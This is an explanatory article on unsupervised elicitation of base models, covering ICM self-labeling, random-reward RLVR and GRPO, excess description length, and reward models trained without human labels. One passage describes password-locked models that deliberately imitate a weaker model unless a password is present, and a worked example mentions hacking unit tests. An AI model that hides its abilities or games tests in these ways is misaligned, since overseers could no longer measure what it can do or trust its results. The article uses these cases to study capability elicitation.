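# Unsupervised elicitation of base models: training on self-generated labels and on spurious rewards

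## How training without correct answers can test what a base model already knows

Unsupervised elicitation methods improve a language model at a task without telling it which answers are correct. In some versions, the model labels a set of examples and then trains on its own labels. In others, it trains by reinforcement learning on a reward that has little to do with correctness, or is even random. Both approaches can raise scores. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, matched the performance of training on correct labels on two benchmarks by using ICM (Internal Coherence Maximization), which searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised one model's mathematics score by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards. These results seem relevant to where a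 model's abilities come from, because a model that improves without being given the answers presumably already had them or the means of reaching them.

### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast quantity of text. Because it continues the text it is given, its output can contain the right answer to a question without reading like an answer. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through further training, gave the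 name and the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Lambert divides it into three kinds: fine-tuning on example instructions and responses, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Fine-tuning further adjusts the model's weights, the numbers set during pretraining, using a smaller and more specific dataset.

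Prompting does not change the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, a few-shot prompt puts some worked examples before it, and a many-shot prompt puts many. Wen and colleagues used as many examples as the model's input would hold, which was 160 for one task. To set a ceiling, the researchers train or prompt one copy of the model with golden labels, which are the benchmark's own correct answers. They train or prompt another copy with labels the model generated, then compare the two scores. If the scores match, the correct answers were not needed for that task.

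### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Eliciting an ability means getting a model to show something it can already do, whereas teaching gives it an ability it lacked. Suppose a hotel receptionist answers the phone in English, so callers can't tell whether the receptionist also speaks Portuguese. The manager then leaves a note, written in English, asking for calls to be answered in Portuguese. If the receptionist grew up in Lisbon, the next caller will hear fluent Portuguese, even though the note contained none. If the receptionist never learned the language, the manager will have to pay for a year of lessons.

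An ability is latent when a base model has it but does not show it under ordinary prompting. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) stress that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same zero-shot score. Fine-tuning can then raise the score in both cases. They argue that the two cases differ in how much the model has to absorb from the training data as its score rises, and they propose a measure of this amount in bits.

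Show the model its training examples one at a time. Before each update, record the loss ℓ, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. Add up these costs over all *n* examples, then subtract what *n* new examples would cost the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

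θ with subscript *i*−1 is the weights just before example *i*, θ* is the final weights, and L_test is the final model's average loss on unseen examples. The difference, called the excess description length, is the information that went from the labels into the weights and that helps on new cases. Suppose two models each see 100 yes-or-no questions, and their loss starts at one bit per answer and finishes at 0.1. One drops to 0.1 after three examples and the other after sixty. Their starting and final losses match, but the first model absorbed 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 bits and the second absorbed 60 × 0.9 = 54.

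A few examples can be enough to elicit an ability a model already has, because they only have to show which kind of response is wanted. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all fair responses until one example settles the choice. Even a single yes-or-no label can rule out seven of eight candidate rules, removing three bits of uncertainty about which rule applies. *Bits That Count*, a companion paper, measured excess description length across several model families, sizes and kinds of task. It found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to comparable performance, in some cases a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap.

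If an ability emerges after little training, that suggests the model already had it, but this is hard to confirm in ordinary models because nobody knows beforehand which abilities are latent. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* uses models that show certain abilities only when a password is in the prompt and imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The experimenters know these abilities are there, so they can check which methods bring them out.

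Lambert extends the idea to all post-training and compares a base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, from which a team gets more speed over the season. The Allen Institute for AI changed only the post-training of a small model, and its average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. But Lambert expects this view to hold only for light post-training. Companies now use so much computation for reinforcement learning that "it was all in the base model" becomes a much bolder claim.

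### The inference

Training without correct answers looks like a way to separate the two cases, since it takes the teacher out of the room. The reasoning goes:

1. The training signal carried no information about which answers are right.
2. After the training, the model performed better on the task.
3. Therefore the ability behind the better performance came from the base model.

For a coin-flip reward, the first premise can be proved. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, take a reward *R* that is 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, drawn independently of the question *X*, the response and the whole earlier history *H* of the training. With *C* for whether the response is correct, they show that

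$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0,$$

which means that the reward and the correctness share zero bits. The proof compares two training runs that use the same random draws but different answer keys. No step consults the key, so both runs end in the same model. This requires every decision in the training to be blind to the key, including when to stop and which saved version to keep. A researcher who keeps whichever version scores best on the test has let some information back in.

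The theorem covers the reward but not the prompt. Mao and colleagues also trained a partly finished version of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with random rewards on strings of random tokens in place of questions. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% by the end of the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23% at any evaluation in any run. The first premise therefore has to mean "no information about which answers are right" rather than the broader "no information about the task", since the instruction describes the task.

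Self-generated labels satisfy the premise only in a looser sense. They must agree with the truth more often than chance for training on them to be useful, but that agreement comes from the model itself. For these labels, the premise is that no information about the correct answers came from outside the model.

The conclusion that an ability "came from the base model" is also weaker than it may sound. As Mao and colleagues point out, a mathematics question determines its own answer, so in one sense the information was already in the question, and training changes whether the model manages to compute it. The conclusion fits an ability that was ready for use as well as one that existed only in pieces until training put them together.

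The inference can go wrong in four ways. The signal may have carried information by a route that the experimenters overlooked. The starting score may have understated the base model's ability because of the answer format or an unsuitable prompt, in which case part of the gain comes from correcting that error. The test answers may have been in the pretraining data, so that the base model supplied them from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers this explanation for the best-known random-reward result. Finally, the gain may be due to chance. Mao and colleagues ran random-reward training eight times from one OLMo-2 checkpoint that began at 13.5%. Four runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four, on average, ended near their starting point or below it.

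### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Most of the experiments with odd rewards modify one standard procedure, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second model trained to score responses. RLVR replaces it with a fixed check that extracts the final answer and gives a reward only if it matches the correct one. *Tulu 3* set the reward at 10, but later studies mostly use 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

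*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for turning these rewards into changes of weights. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question.

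It begins by sampling a group of *G* responses to one question; the DeepSeekMath team used 64. The checker gives each response its reward *r*. The algorithm then computes an advantage *A* for each response, subtracting the group's mean reward *m* and dividing by the group's standard deviation *s*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first response had been right, its advantage would be about +1.73 and each of the others would get about −0.58, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one.

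Two details of the arithmetic matter in practice. The figures above use the population standard deviation, which divides by *G*, as do Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Software that divides by *G* − 1 would return ±0.87 for the first group, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends. And if all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the question contributes no learning signal. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

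Last comes the update. Every token in a response inherits that response's advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, by maximizing

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\bar{S}_1 + \dots + \bar{S}_G}{G}\right], \qquad S_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}$$

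Here *S* with subscripts *i* and *t* is the term for token *t* of response *i*, and the bar marks its average over the tokens of that response. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the response. The last term, with weight β, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, and some later versions omit it.

The "clip" term limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a token that had probability 0.50 stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.60 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.40 if its advantage is negative. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio of new to old probability equals 1, so clipping has an effect only when the trainer takes several steps on the same responses.

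This calculation does not depend on where the ones and zeros came from. Four coin tosses that land 1, 0, 0, 1 yield the same advantages as four accurate grades with those values. With a fair coin, seven in eight groups of four will on average contain both values and so produce an update. Chen and colleagues prove that under such rewards each response's advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero. One would expect the updates to cancel out over time. The first proposed reason why they might not was a bias introduced by clipping.

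### Scores and benchmarks

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of questions that a model gets right with one sampled answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model solves a question with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. At *p* = 0.05, that chance is 5% for one try and 96% for 64 tries.

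Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged, the model has become more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in DeepSeekMath, using a reward that tracked correctness. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the majority answer among *K* samples but did not improve pass@K. They concluded that training seemed to bring forward correct responses already among the model's likely outputs, without improving its fundamental capabilities. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, so it can overstate ability when *k* is large and there are few possible answers.

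Three sets of competition problems recur in the experiments:

- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a collection of competition questions in algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects.
- AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students, originally multiple-choice papers, though researchers usually ask models for the answer itself.
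- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder paper for the top scorers on the AMC, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

The benchmarks differ a good deal in size. One question is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 but 3.3 on a year's AIME, which has 30 questions across two versions. A model that gets two more AIME questions right by luck appears to have improved by almost seven points.

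## Fine-tuning a base model on the labels it finds most coherent

After ICM finds the most coherent labels for a set of examples, Wen and colleagues (June 2025, revised January 2026) fine-tune the same base model on them. In their benchmark experiments, each example is a claim followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is the next word, either True or False. The base model already gives a probability to each possible next word, so ICM can score a set of labels without a second model.

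### The score

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others. Take a set *D* of *N* examples *x* with labels *y*. To score one label, put the other *N* − 1 examples into the prompt with their labels, add the remaining claim, and read off the probability that the model gives to that claim's current label. Repeat this for each label in turn and add up the logarithms:

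$$P_\theta(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and the backslash means "without". The sum is zero if the model is certain of every label, and it falls further below zero as the labels get harder to predict. Labels score well when they all follow a concept that the model has already learned, because the other examples then reveal the concept and the concept settles the remaining label.

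Labels can also be easy to predict for a trivial reason. When every example in a prompt carries the label True, a language model tends to continue with True whatever the next claim is about. To discourage this, ICM counts contradictions:

$$I(D) = \sum_{i,\,j} c_{ij}$$

Both *i* and *j* run over the whole set, and *c* with subscripts *i* and *j* equals 1 if the labels of examples *i* and *j* contradict each other and 0 otherwise. (The paper's wording is ambiguous, but only this reading makes the sum a count of contradictions.) Two solutions to the same mathematics problem contradict each other if both are labeled True but their final answers differ. The claims "response A is better than response B" and "response B is better than response A" also contradict each other if both are labeled True.

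The final score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P_\theta(D) - I(D)$$

where α sets the weight of predictability against contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

ICM receives some outside information because the researchers write its consistency rules. The rule for comparisons provides very little, since an answer key and its exact reverse satisfy it equally well. The mathematics rule provides slightly more. It favors labeling correct solutions True because correct solutions to a problem all share one final answer, while incorrect ones can differ.

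### A worked example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether other code works, and a programmer can hack them by making them pass without fixing the code. Statements 1 and 2 must receive opposite labels, and so must statements 3 and 4. The paper gives no probabilities for this example, so the ones below are invented. The logarithms are natural, and for simplicity the four labels in each row are equally predictable.

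| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Invented probability of each label, given the other three | *P* | *I* | *U* at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The sensible labeling in the first row scores higher than the other two consistent ones. The second row reverses every label and is just as orderly, but the model would have to treat lying as harmless, which goes against most of what it read in pretraining. In the third row, the labels mark both honesty and hacking tests as good, so neither pair helps the model predict the other.

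But the all-True labeling has the highest score. It contains two contradictory pairs, each of which the double sum counts twice, and the penalty of 4 is too small to offset its better predictability. With these numbers, the sensible labeling would score highest only if α were below about 18.5. A larger dataset of such pairs would not help, because predictability and contradictions both grow in proportion to the number of examples. Wen and colleagues found in practice that maximizing *U* still left many contradictions among the labels, so they added a separate step to repair them.

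### The search

A training set of 2,560 claims has about 10^770 possible labelings, so ICM cannot score them all. Instead, it uses a search inspired by simulated annealing, which avoids getting stuck by accepting some changes for the worse early on and fewer as it goes on.

1. Choose eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw another example, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabeled examples with a logical tie to a labeled one, such as another solution to the same problem, are about 100 times as likely to come up.
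3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable, with the current labeled set in the prompt.
4. Look for contradictions. For a contradictory pair, list the consistent ways of labeling both examples and take the one with the highest *U*.
5. Compare the new *U* with the old one. Keep the change if the score rose. If it fell, keep the change with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and on how long the search has run.

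The search starts with a small number of labels as a compromise between labeling no examples and labeling all of them. With no starting labels, the model had too little context to understand the task and labeled almost at random. When the researchers gave every example a starting label, either at random or by zero-shot prompting, the search often got stuck near those poor initial labels. Step 2 can revisit labeled examples, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.

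A figure in the paper shows one round. The current set marks "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true. The search draws "5 + 5 = 10" and labels it True, which contradicts the first entry. ICM can resolve the contradiction by rejecting either "5 + 5 = 10" or "5 + 5 = 8". Rejecting "5 + 5 = 8" scores higher, so ICM corrects the old mistake. If ICM computed the score before the repair, a correct new label could score poorly merely because it contradicted old errors.

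The paper's pseudocode and figure treat repairs differently, which affects the worked example. In the pseudocode, a repair takes effect only if it raises *U*. Suppose the search has reached the all-True labeling and tries changing statement 1 to False. The model gave True a probability of 0.95 in that context, so False has 0.05. That label would contribute 50 × log 0.05, or about −150, to the score, so the repair fails. In the figure, the search chooses only among consistent options, so it cannot settle on the all-True labeling.

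Step 5 uses a "temperature" *T*, which starts at 10 and falls with the number of rounds *n*:

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \log n}\right), \qquad \Pr(\text{keep a worse set}) = e^{\Delta / T}$$

where Δ is the change in *U*, a negative number in this case. By the tenth round *T* is about 3, and by the thousandth about 1.3. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of surviving in the first round and a 2% chance in the thousandth.

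This also explains why α sometimes has to be lowered. Each new label adds a negative term to *P*, so it lowers the score unless it makes the other labels more predictable. At α = 50, a label with a probability of 0.90 lowers the score by 5.3 points, and in the thousandth round the search would accept it less than 2% of the time. At α = 20, it lowers the score by 2.1 points, and the search would accept it 19% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that a large α usually gave better labels but could make the search reject too many of them. They chose the value by watching the speed of the search on the training data, without using any correct answers.

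In a test on 128 examples, ICM needed between 2.0 and 3.9 rounds per example, depending on the task. Each round takes a lot of compute because the model must recompute *P* by predicting every label in the set separately, with all the others in the prompt. The total work therefore grows with the square of the number of labels, and the whole set must fit into the model's input.

For long examples, the revised paper gives a variant that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. The variant labels the whole dataset once and splits it into several parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. Within each group of logically connected examples, it keeps the most confident label and changes the others to agree with it. It then repeats the procedure with a new split. Each label depends on most of the other labels instead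 of all of them, and each fine-tuned model produces many labels.

### Four tasks

The task in GSM8K-verification is to judge whether a proposed solution to a grade-school math word problem is correct. Wen and colleagues sampled several solutions from language models for each problem in the GSM8K benchmark. One solution, to a problem about a boy with ten boxes of pencils, works through the arithmetic and concludes that each box held five. The golden labels cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. To produce them, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the intermediate steps with the benchmark's own solution, so the labels are partly a model's work.

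TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the task is to judge proposed answers. In one example, the question is which cities get less rain than Boston, and the proposed answer is San Francisco and Los Angeles.

In Alpaca, each example contains a user's request and two responses, and the model judges whether one response is more helpful and harmless than the other. The labels are human opinions rather than verifiable answers. Each training example has one annotator's opinion as its label, and the researchers took the majority of four human opinions as the correct label for each test example.

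The fourth task uses pairs of posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus, one by a man and one by a woman, and the model picks the one more likely to be by a man. The researchers wanted a task on which base models far outperform people. Five native speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork labeled 100 test pairs and got 60% right. On the 48 pairs whose human labels were used for prompting, they got 53.8% right.

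### The results

The training sets for the first three tasks held 2,048 to 2,560 examples. GSM8K-verification used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model, and the other tasks used the 70B version. Fine-tuning made three passes over the data. It updated all the weights of the 8B model, but only a small set of added weights for the 70B model.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The zero-shot figures are approximate and come from a carefully tuned prompt meant to make a base model behave like an assistant. For the last column, the researchers generated ten labels per example with OpenAI's GPT-4o and fine-tuned the Llama models on the majority label.

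| Task | Base model, zero-shot | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 |
| Author gender | 65 | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 |

On GSM8K-verification and TruthfulQA, ICM closed about 96% of the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with golden labels. The remaining gap was 1.1 points on each, not much more than the variation across three training runs. For these models and training sets of this size, golden labels were almost no better than labels the models generated themselves.

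In the Alpaca experiment, which Wen and colleagues present as a win over human supervision, each human label was one person's opinion from a crowdsourced dataset. The 2.5-point margin corresponds to about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. The model seems to have predicted the majority opinion of four people at least as well after training on its own labels as after training on labels from single annotators. The result doesn't show how ICM would compare with careful expert labels.

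On author gender, ICM reached about 80% accuracy and the annotators 60%, a gap much too large to attribute to the small sample of 100 pairs. No one told the model which cues to use, so it must have learned statistical differences between men's and women's blogs during pretraining. Of the four tasks, this is the clearest case of an ability that the human labels could not have taught, because those labels were barely better than chance.

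ICM also beat Meta's own post-trained chat versions of the Llama models by a wide margin in zero-shot tests. That comparison is limited, though. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary for Anthropic's website, that to their knowledge Meta had not trained the chat model directly on these tasks.

On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of the golden labels with Llama 3.1 8B but came close to them with the 70B model. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that ICM improves with the base model, as one would expect of a method that can only elicit what the model already knows. On this reading, the 8B model learned something about common misconceptions from the golden labels that it could not work out from its own. Two model sizes on one task are weak evidence for a trend, but the difference is in the expected direction.

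The researchers write that they were at first "very skeptical" because the scores were so close to those from training on the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on several datasets and copied the data into a new file without the labels before running the algorithm again. One of them also reproduced the findings independently with different code on the base model of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

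In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that they could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca and author gender with the published code, and that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the golden labels. Such a leak could help explain why ICM beat GPT-4o's labels by nine points on TruthfulQA but by less than three on every other task. The choice of benchmarks may also make ICM look better than it is. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that datasets of this kind tend to have balanced labels, a clear answer to every item, and no feature that stands out to the model more than truth.

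### Do the errors matter, or only how many there are?

ICM's labels contain mistakes, yet training on them worked almost as well as training on correct labels. To test whether this was only because the models tolerate some noise, Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was exactly as accurate as ICM's but had its errors in random places. They put each set into a many-shot prompt for the Llama models, and ICM's labels gave substantially better results on every benchmark they tested. They suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

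A hypothetical example shows how large that difference can be. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, and ICM returns exactly those 100 judgments as labels. Suppose also that a second, fully correct set of labels has 20 flipped at random. On average, 16 of the flips will hit claims that the model judges correctly, and 4 will hit claims that it gets wrong. This second set is also 80% accurate, but it conflicts with the model's judgment on 32 claims: the 16 it judges correctly whose labels were flipped, and the 16 it gets wrong whose labels were not. ICM's labels never conflict with the model's judgments, whereas about a third of the randomly flipped set does not fit the concept the model would otherwise have inferred.

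The control therefore shows that accuracy alone does not decide how useful the labels are. It supports the elicitation account, since labels that match the model's existing judgment seem to work by getting the model to apply that judgment. But it cannot show that the judgment concerns truth. If the model's judgment instead followed a widespread belief that is right 80% of the time, labels based on that belief would be just as coherent and could outperform labels with random errors in the same way.

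The control also does not show that ICM's elaborate search is necessary. A much simpler procedure would pass the same test if its mistakes also followed the model's own judgment. The control cannot detect a leak of correct answers, because the comparison set matches the accuracy of ICM's labels regardless of where that accuracy came from. The researchers ran it only with prompts, where a few odd examples may do more harm than they would among thousands in fine-tuning.

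*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a later study of survey questions about people's values, suggests something similar. It used the Llama 3.1 8B base model to produce ICM labels and put them into prompts for the post-trained version. It checked whether the model accepted exactly one of two opposite answers, such as "Agree" and "Disagree". The model contradicted itself less often with ICM's labels in the prompt than with the correct ones. Coherent examples seem to make the model's new answers more coherent.

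### Starting from wrong labels

The search begins with eight labels, so bad initial labels might reduce its accuracy. Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, starting the search from eight correct, eight random or eight wrong labels. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting from wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately.

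The eight wrong labels in the last result consistently demonstrate the opposite task. If the model had merely continued the pattern in its prompt, the search would have ended with the reversed labeling and an accuracy far below chance. Later rounds corrected the wrong labels, evidently because the words "True" and "False" kept enough of their ordinary meaning. This agrees with the second row of the worked example, where the reversed labeling is coherent but less probable. So the small amount of text that defines the task affects the labeling even when the initial labels are wrong.

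### Which part of the score does the work?

Without the contradiction count and the repairs, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, where the search seldom ended up giving every claim the same label, but on Alpaca it almost always ended up with a single label. The paper does not explain the difference. Even after training, the model agreed with the majority opinion on only 68% of the Alpaca comparisons, which suggests that its judgment of which response is better was presumably little help in predicting each label from the others. Labels based on that judgment would then have less of an advantage over labeling every comparison True.

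Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason for ICM's success and that consistency mostly prevents collapse. Removing consistency often left the best runs as good as before but made results less reliable. They add that predictability probably enforces subtler kinds of consistency that no simple rule could express. One reader of their forum post about the method, who was replicating it, thought that consistency mattered much more, along with the words that name the concept, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness". Another reader, who was mentoring follow-up experiments, later doubted that mutual predictability was essential.

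There is also a theoretical case for looking for predictable labels. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of their joint probability, which they build up one label at a time:

$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_{i-1}, y_{i-1})\big)$$

Each label here can draw support only from earlier ones, so the first must be probable without support from any other label. In ICM's sum, every label supports every other, so the support can be circular. In the all-True labeling, for example, each True is probable only because of the other Trues.

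Qiu and colleagues consider a learner that has some correct labels and must choose among many labelings that fit them. They prove that preferring labelings that have high probability under a prior distribution guarantees a minimum accuracy, and that the guarantee is tightest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generated the data. For language tasks, a pretrained model is the best such prior available. On this account, the supervision in ICM comes from the pretraining text. However, the theorem does not fully apply to ICM because it assumes some correct labels, and they only conjecture about when coherence alone is enough. They also found ICM's two-way sum difficult or impossible to analyze in the same way.

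### Could the models have memorized the answers?

All the public benchmarks predate Llama 3.1, so their questions and answers may have been in its pretraining data. Wen and colleagues cannot check this because Meta has not released that data. In the revised paper, they give four reasons to worry less about contamination.

They note that the base models' zero-shot scores were close to chance, but this is weak evidence against memorization. A model that has seen the TruthfulQA answer list, like one that has the ability to work out the answers, might score poorly until some examples make the task clear.

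The researchers also turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false judgments. This makes memorization somewhat less of a concern for GSM8K, because the solutions to judge were new ones written by language models. But a model that remembered the final answer to a problem could still use it to check a new solution. The change is smaller for TruthfulQA, because the claims to judge are the benchmark's own answer choices.

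Their third reason is that most of the experiments used Llama models. Random rewards raise the benchmark scores of Qwen models but not of Llama models, and the researchers attribute the Qwen gains to serious leaks of test data. Using Llama therefore makes it less likely that memorized mathematics problems explain the GSM8K result. This argument has little bearing on TruthfulQA or the blog posts.

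The last reason is the most convincing. Wen and colleagues also applied ICM to Anthropic's private data for training its assistants. The revised paper states that the Claude model they used was not pretrained on this data.

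## Training an assistant and eliciting moral judgments without human labels

A comparison of two assistant responses can be thousands of tokens long, so only a few of Anthropic's production examples would fit into one prompt. Wen and colleagues labeled this data with scalable ICM, the fine-tuning variant from the January 2026 version of their paper.

### Scalable ICM

Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each label would take 5,000 training runs for 5,000 comparisons. Scalable ICM needs far fewer because it leaves out a label's whole part of the data, or fold, instead of the label alone:

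$$P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;\approx\; P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus D_{t_i}\big)$$

Here *D* with subscript *t_i* is the fold that contains example *i*. With ten folds, ten copies of the model would each train on 4,500 labels and relabel the remaining 500.

When two labels contradict each other, the more confident one is kept. If a copy gives "A is better than B" a 0.9 probability of being true and "B is better than A" a 0.6 probability, the second label is changed to False. Both claims have to be in the same fold, because otherwise a copy could label one simply by reversing the other's label.

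Scalable ICM never computes the score *U*, so it can't reject a change that lowers *U*. It also begins by labeling the whole dataset, and the original search often got stuck when it started that way. Wen and colleagues do not compare the two algorithms on the same data, so ICM's benchmark results are only indirect evidence about the labels used to train the assistant.

### From labels to an assistant

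The researchers assembled 5,000 pairs of responses and described the task as "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The base model of Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those labels to produce a reward model. For comparison, they trained another reward model on the same pairs with production-grade human labels.

Each reward model was then used to train one assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. In each episode, the assistant answered a mathematics, coding or instruction-following prompt, and the reward model scored the answer. Both assistants then answered prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for testing reward models, and the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored their answers. The two assistants scored about equally on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and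 safety and lower on mathematics and code.

The June 2025 version of the paper reported a different experiment with a stronger result.

| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that produced the labels | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Labeled pairs | 6,000 from ICM, extended to almost 400,000 | 5,000 from scalable ICM |
| Base model of the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
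| Episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Production reward model that judged | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's | Claude 4 Opus's |
| ICM reward model against the human-label one | Ahead on RewardBench, 75.0% to 72.2% | Behind on RewardBench |
| ICM assistant against the human-label one | Won 60% of comparisons | Level on average |

In June, Wen and colleagues used ICM for the first 6,000 labels, trained a preliminary reward model on them and used that model to label the rest. The 60% figure compares two weak, lightly trained assistants. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on far more data, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-label assistant. By January the researchers had changed the models, the algorithm, the amount of data, the length of training and the judge, so it's impossible to tell from the two experiments which change removed ICM's lead.

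The January paper's tests of reward models are easier to interpret, because they vary the base model while holding the number of pairs fixed. With 5,000 pairs, the average RewardBench accuracy of ICM's reward model rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels improved even more, so ICM's was slightly ahead with Haiku but behind with Sonnet. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, ICM came closer to matching golden labels with the larger Llama model.

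Much of Sonnet's shortfall seems to come from two difficult test sets, one for chat and one for mathematics. Most of the reward models did little better than chance on them, but Sonnet reached 66% after training on the 5,000 human labels. Those labels evidently supplied something that Sonnet's own labels lacked. Wen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an unsupervised method can't go beyond the base model's latent abilities. They still expect such methods to win once models are broadly superhuman at the relevant tasks, but the change from Haiku to Sonnet doesn't support that expectation.

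ICM looks better when human labels are scarce. With Sonnet, 5,000 ICM labels beat 512 human labels by 6% on average, and with Haiku by 15.2%.

### The judge and the task description

Both experiments used a production reward model to judge which assistant was better. Anthropic presumably trained these models on people's preferences, so human labels influenced the evaluation even though ICM did not use them in training. The results are good evidence that ICM can approximate a standard that an AI company already applies, but much weaker evidence that it would work on the tasks it is meant for, which are too hard for people to judge.

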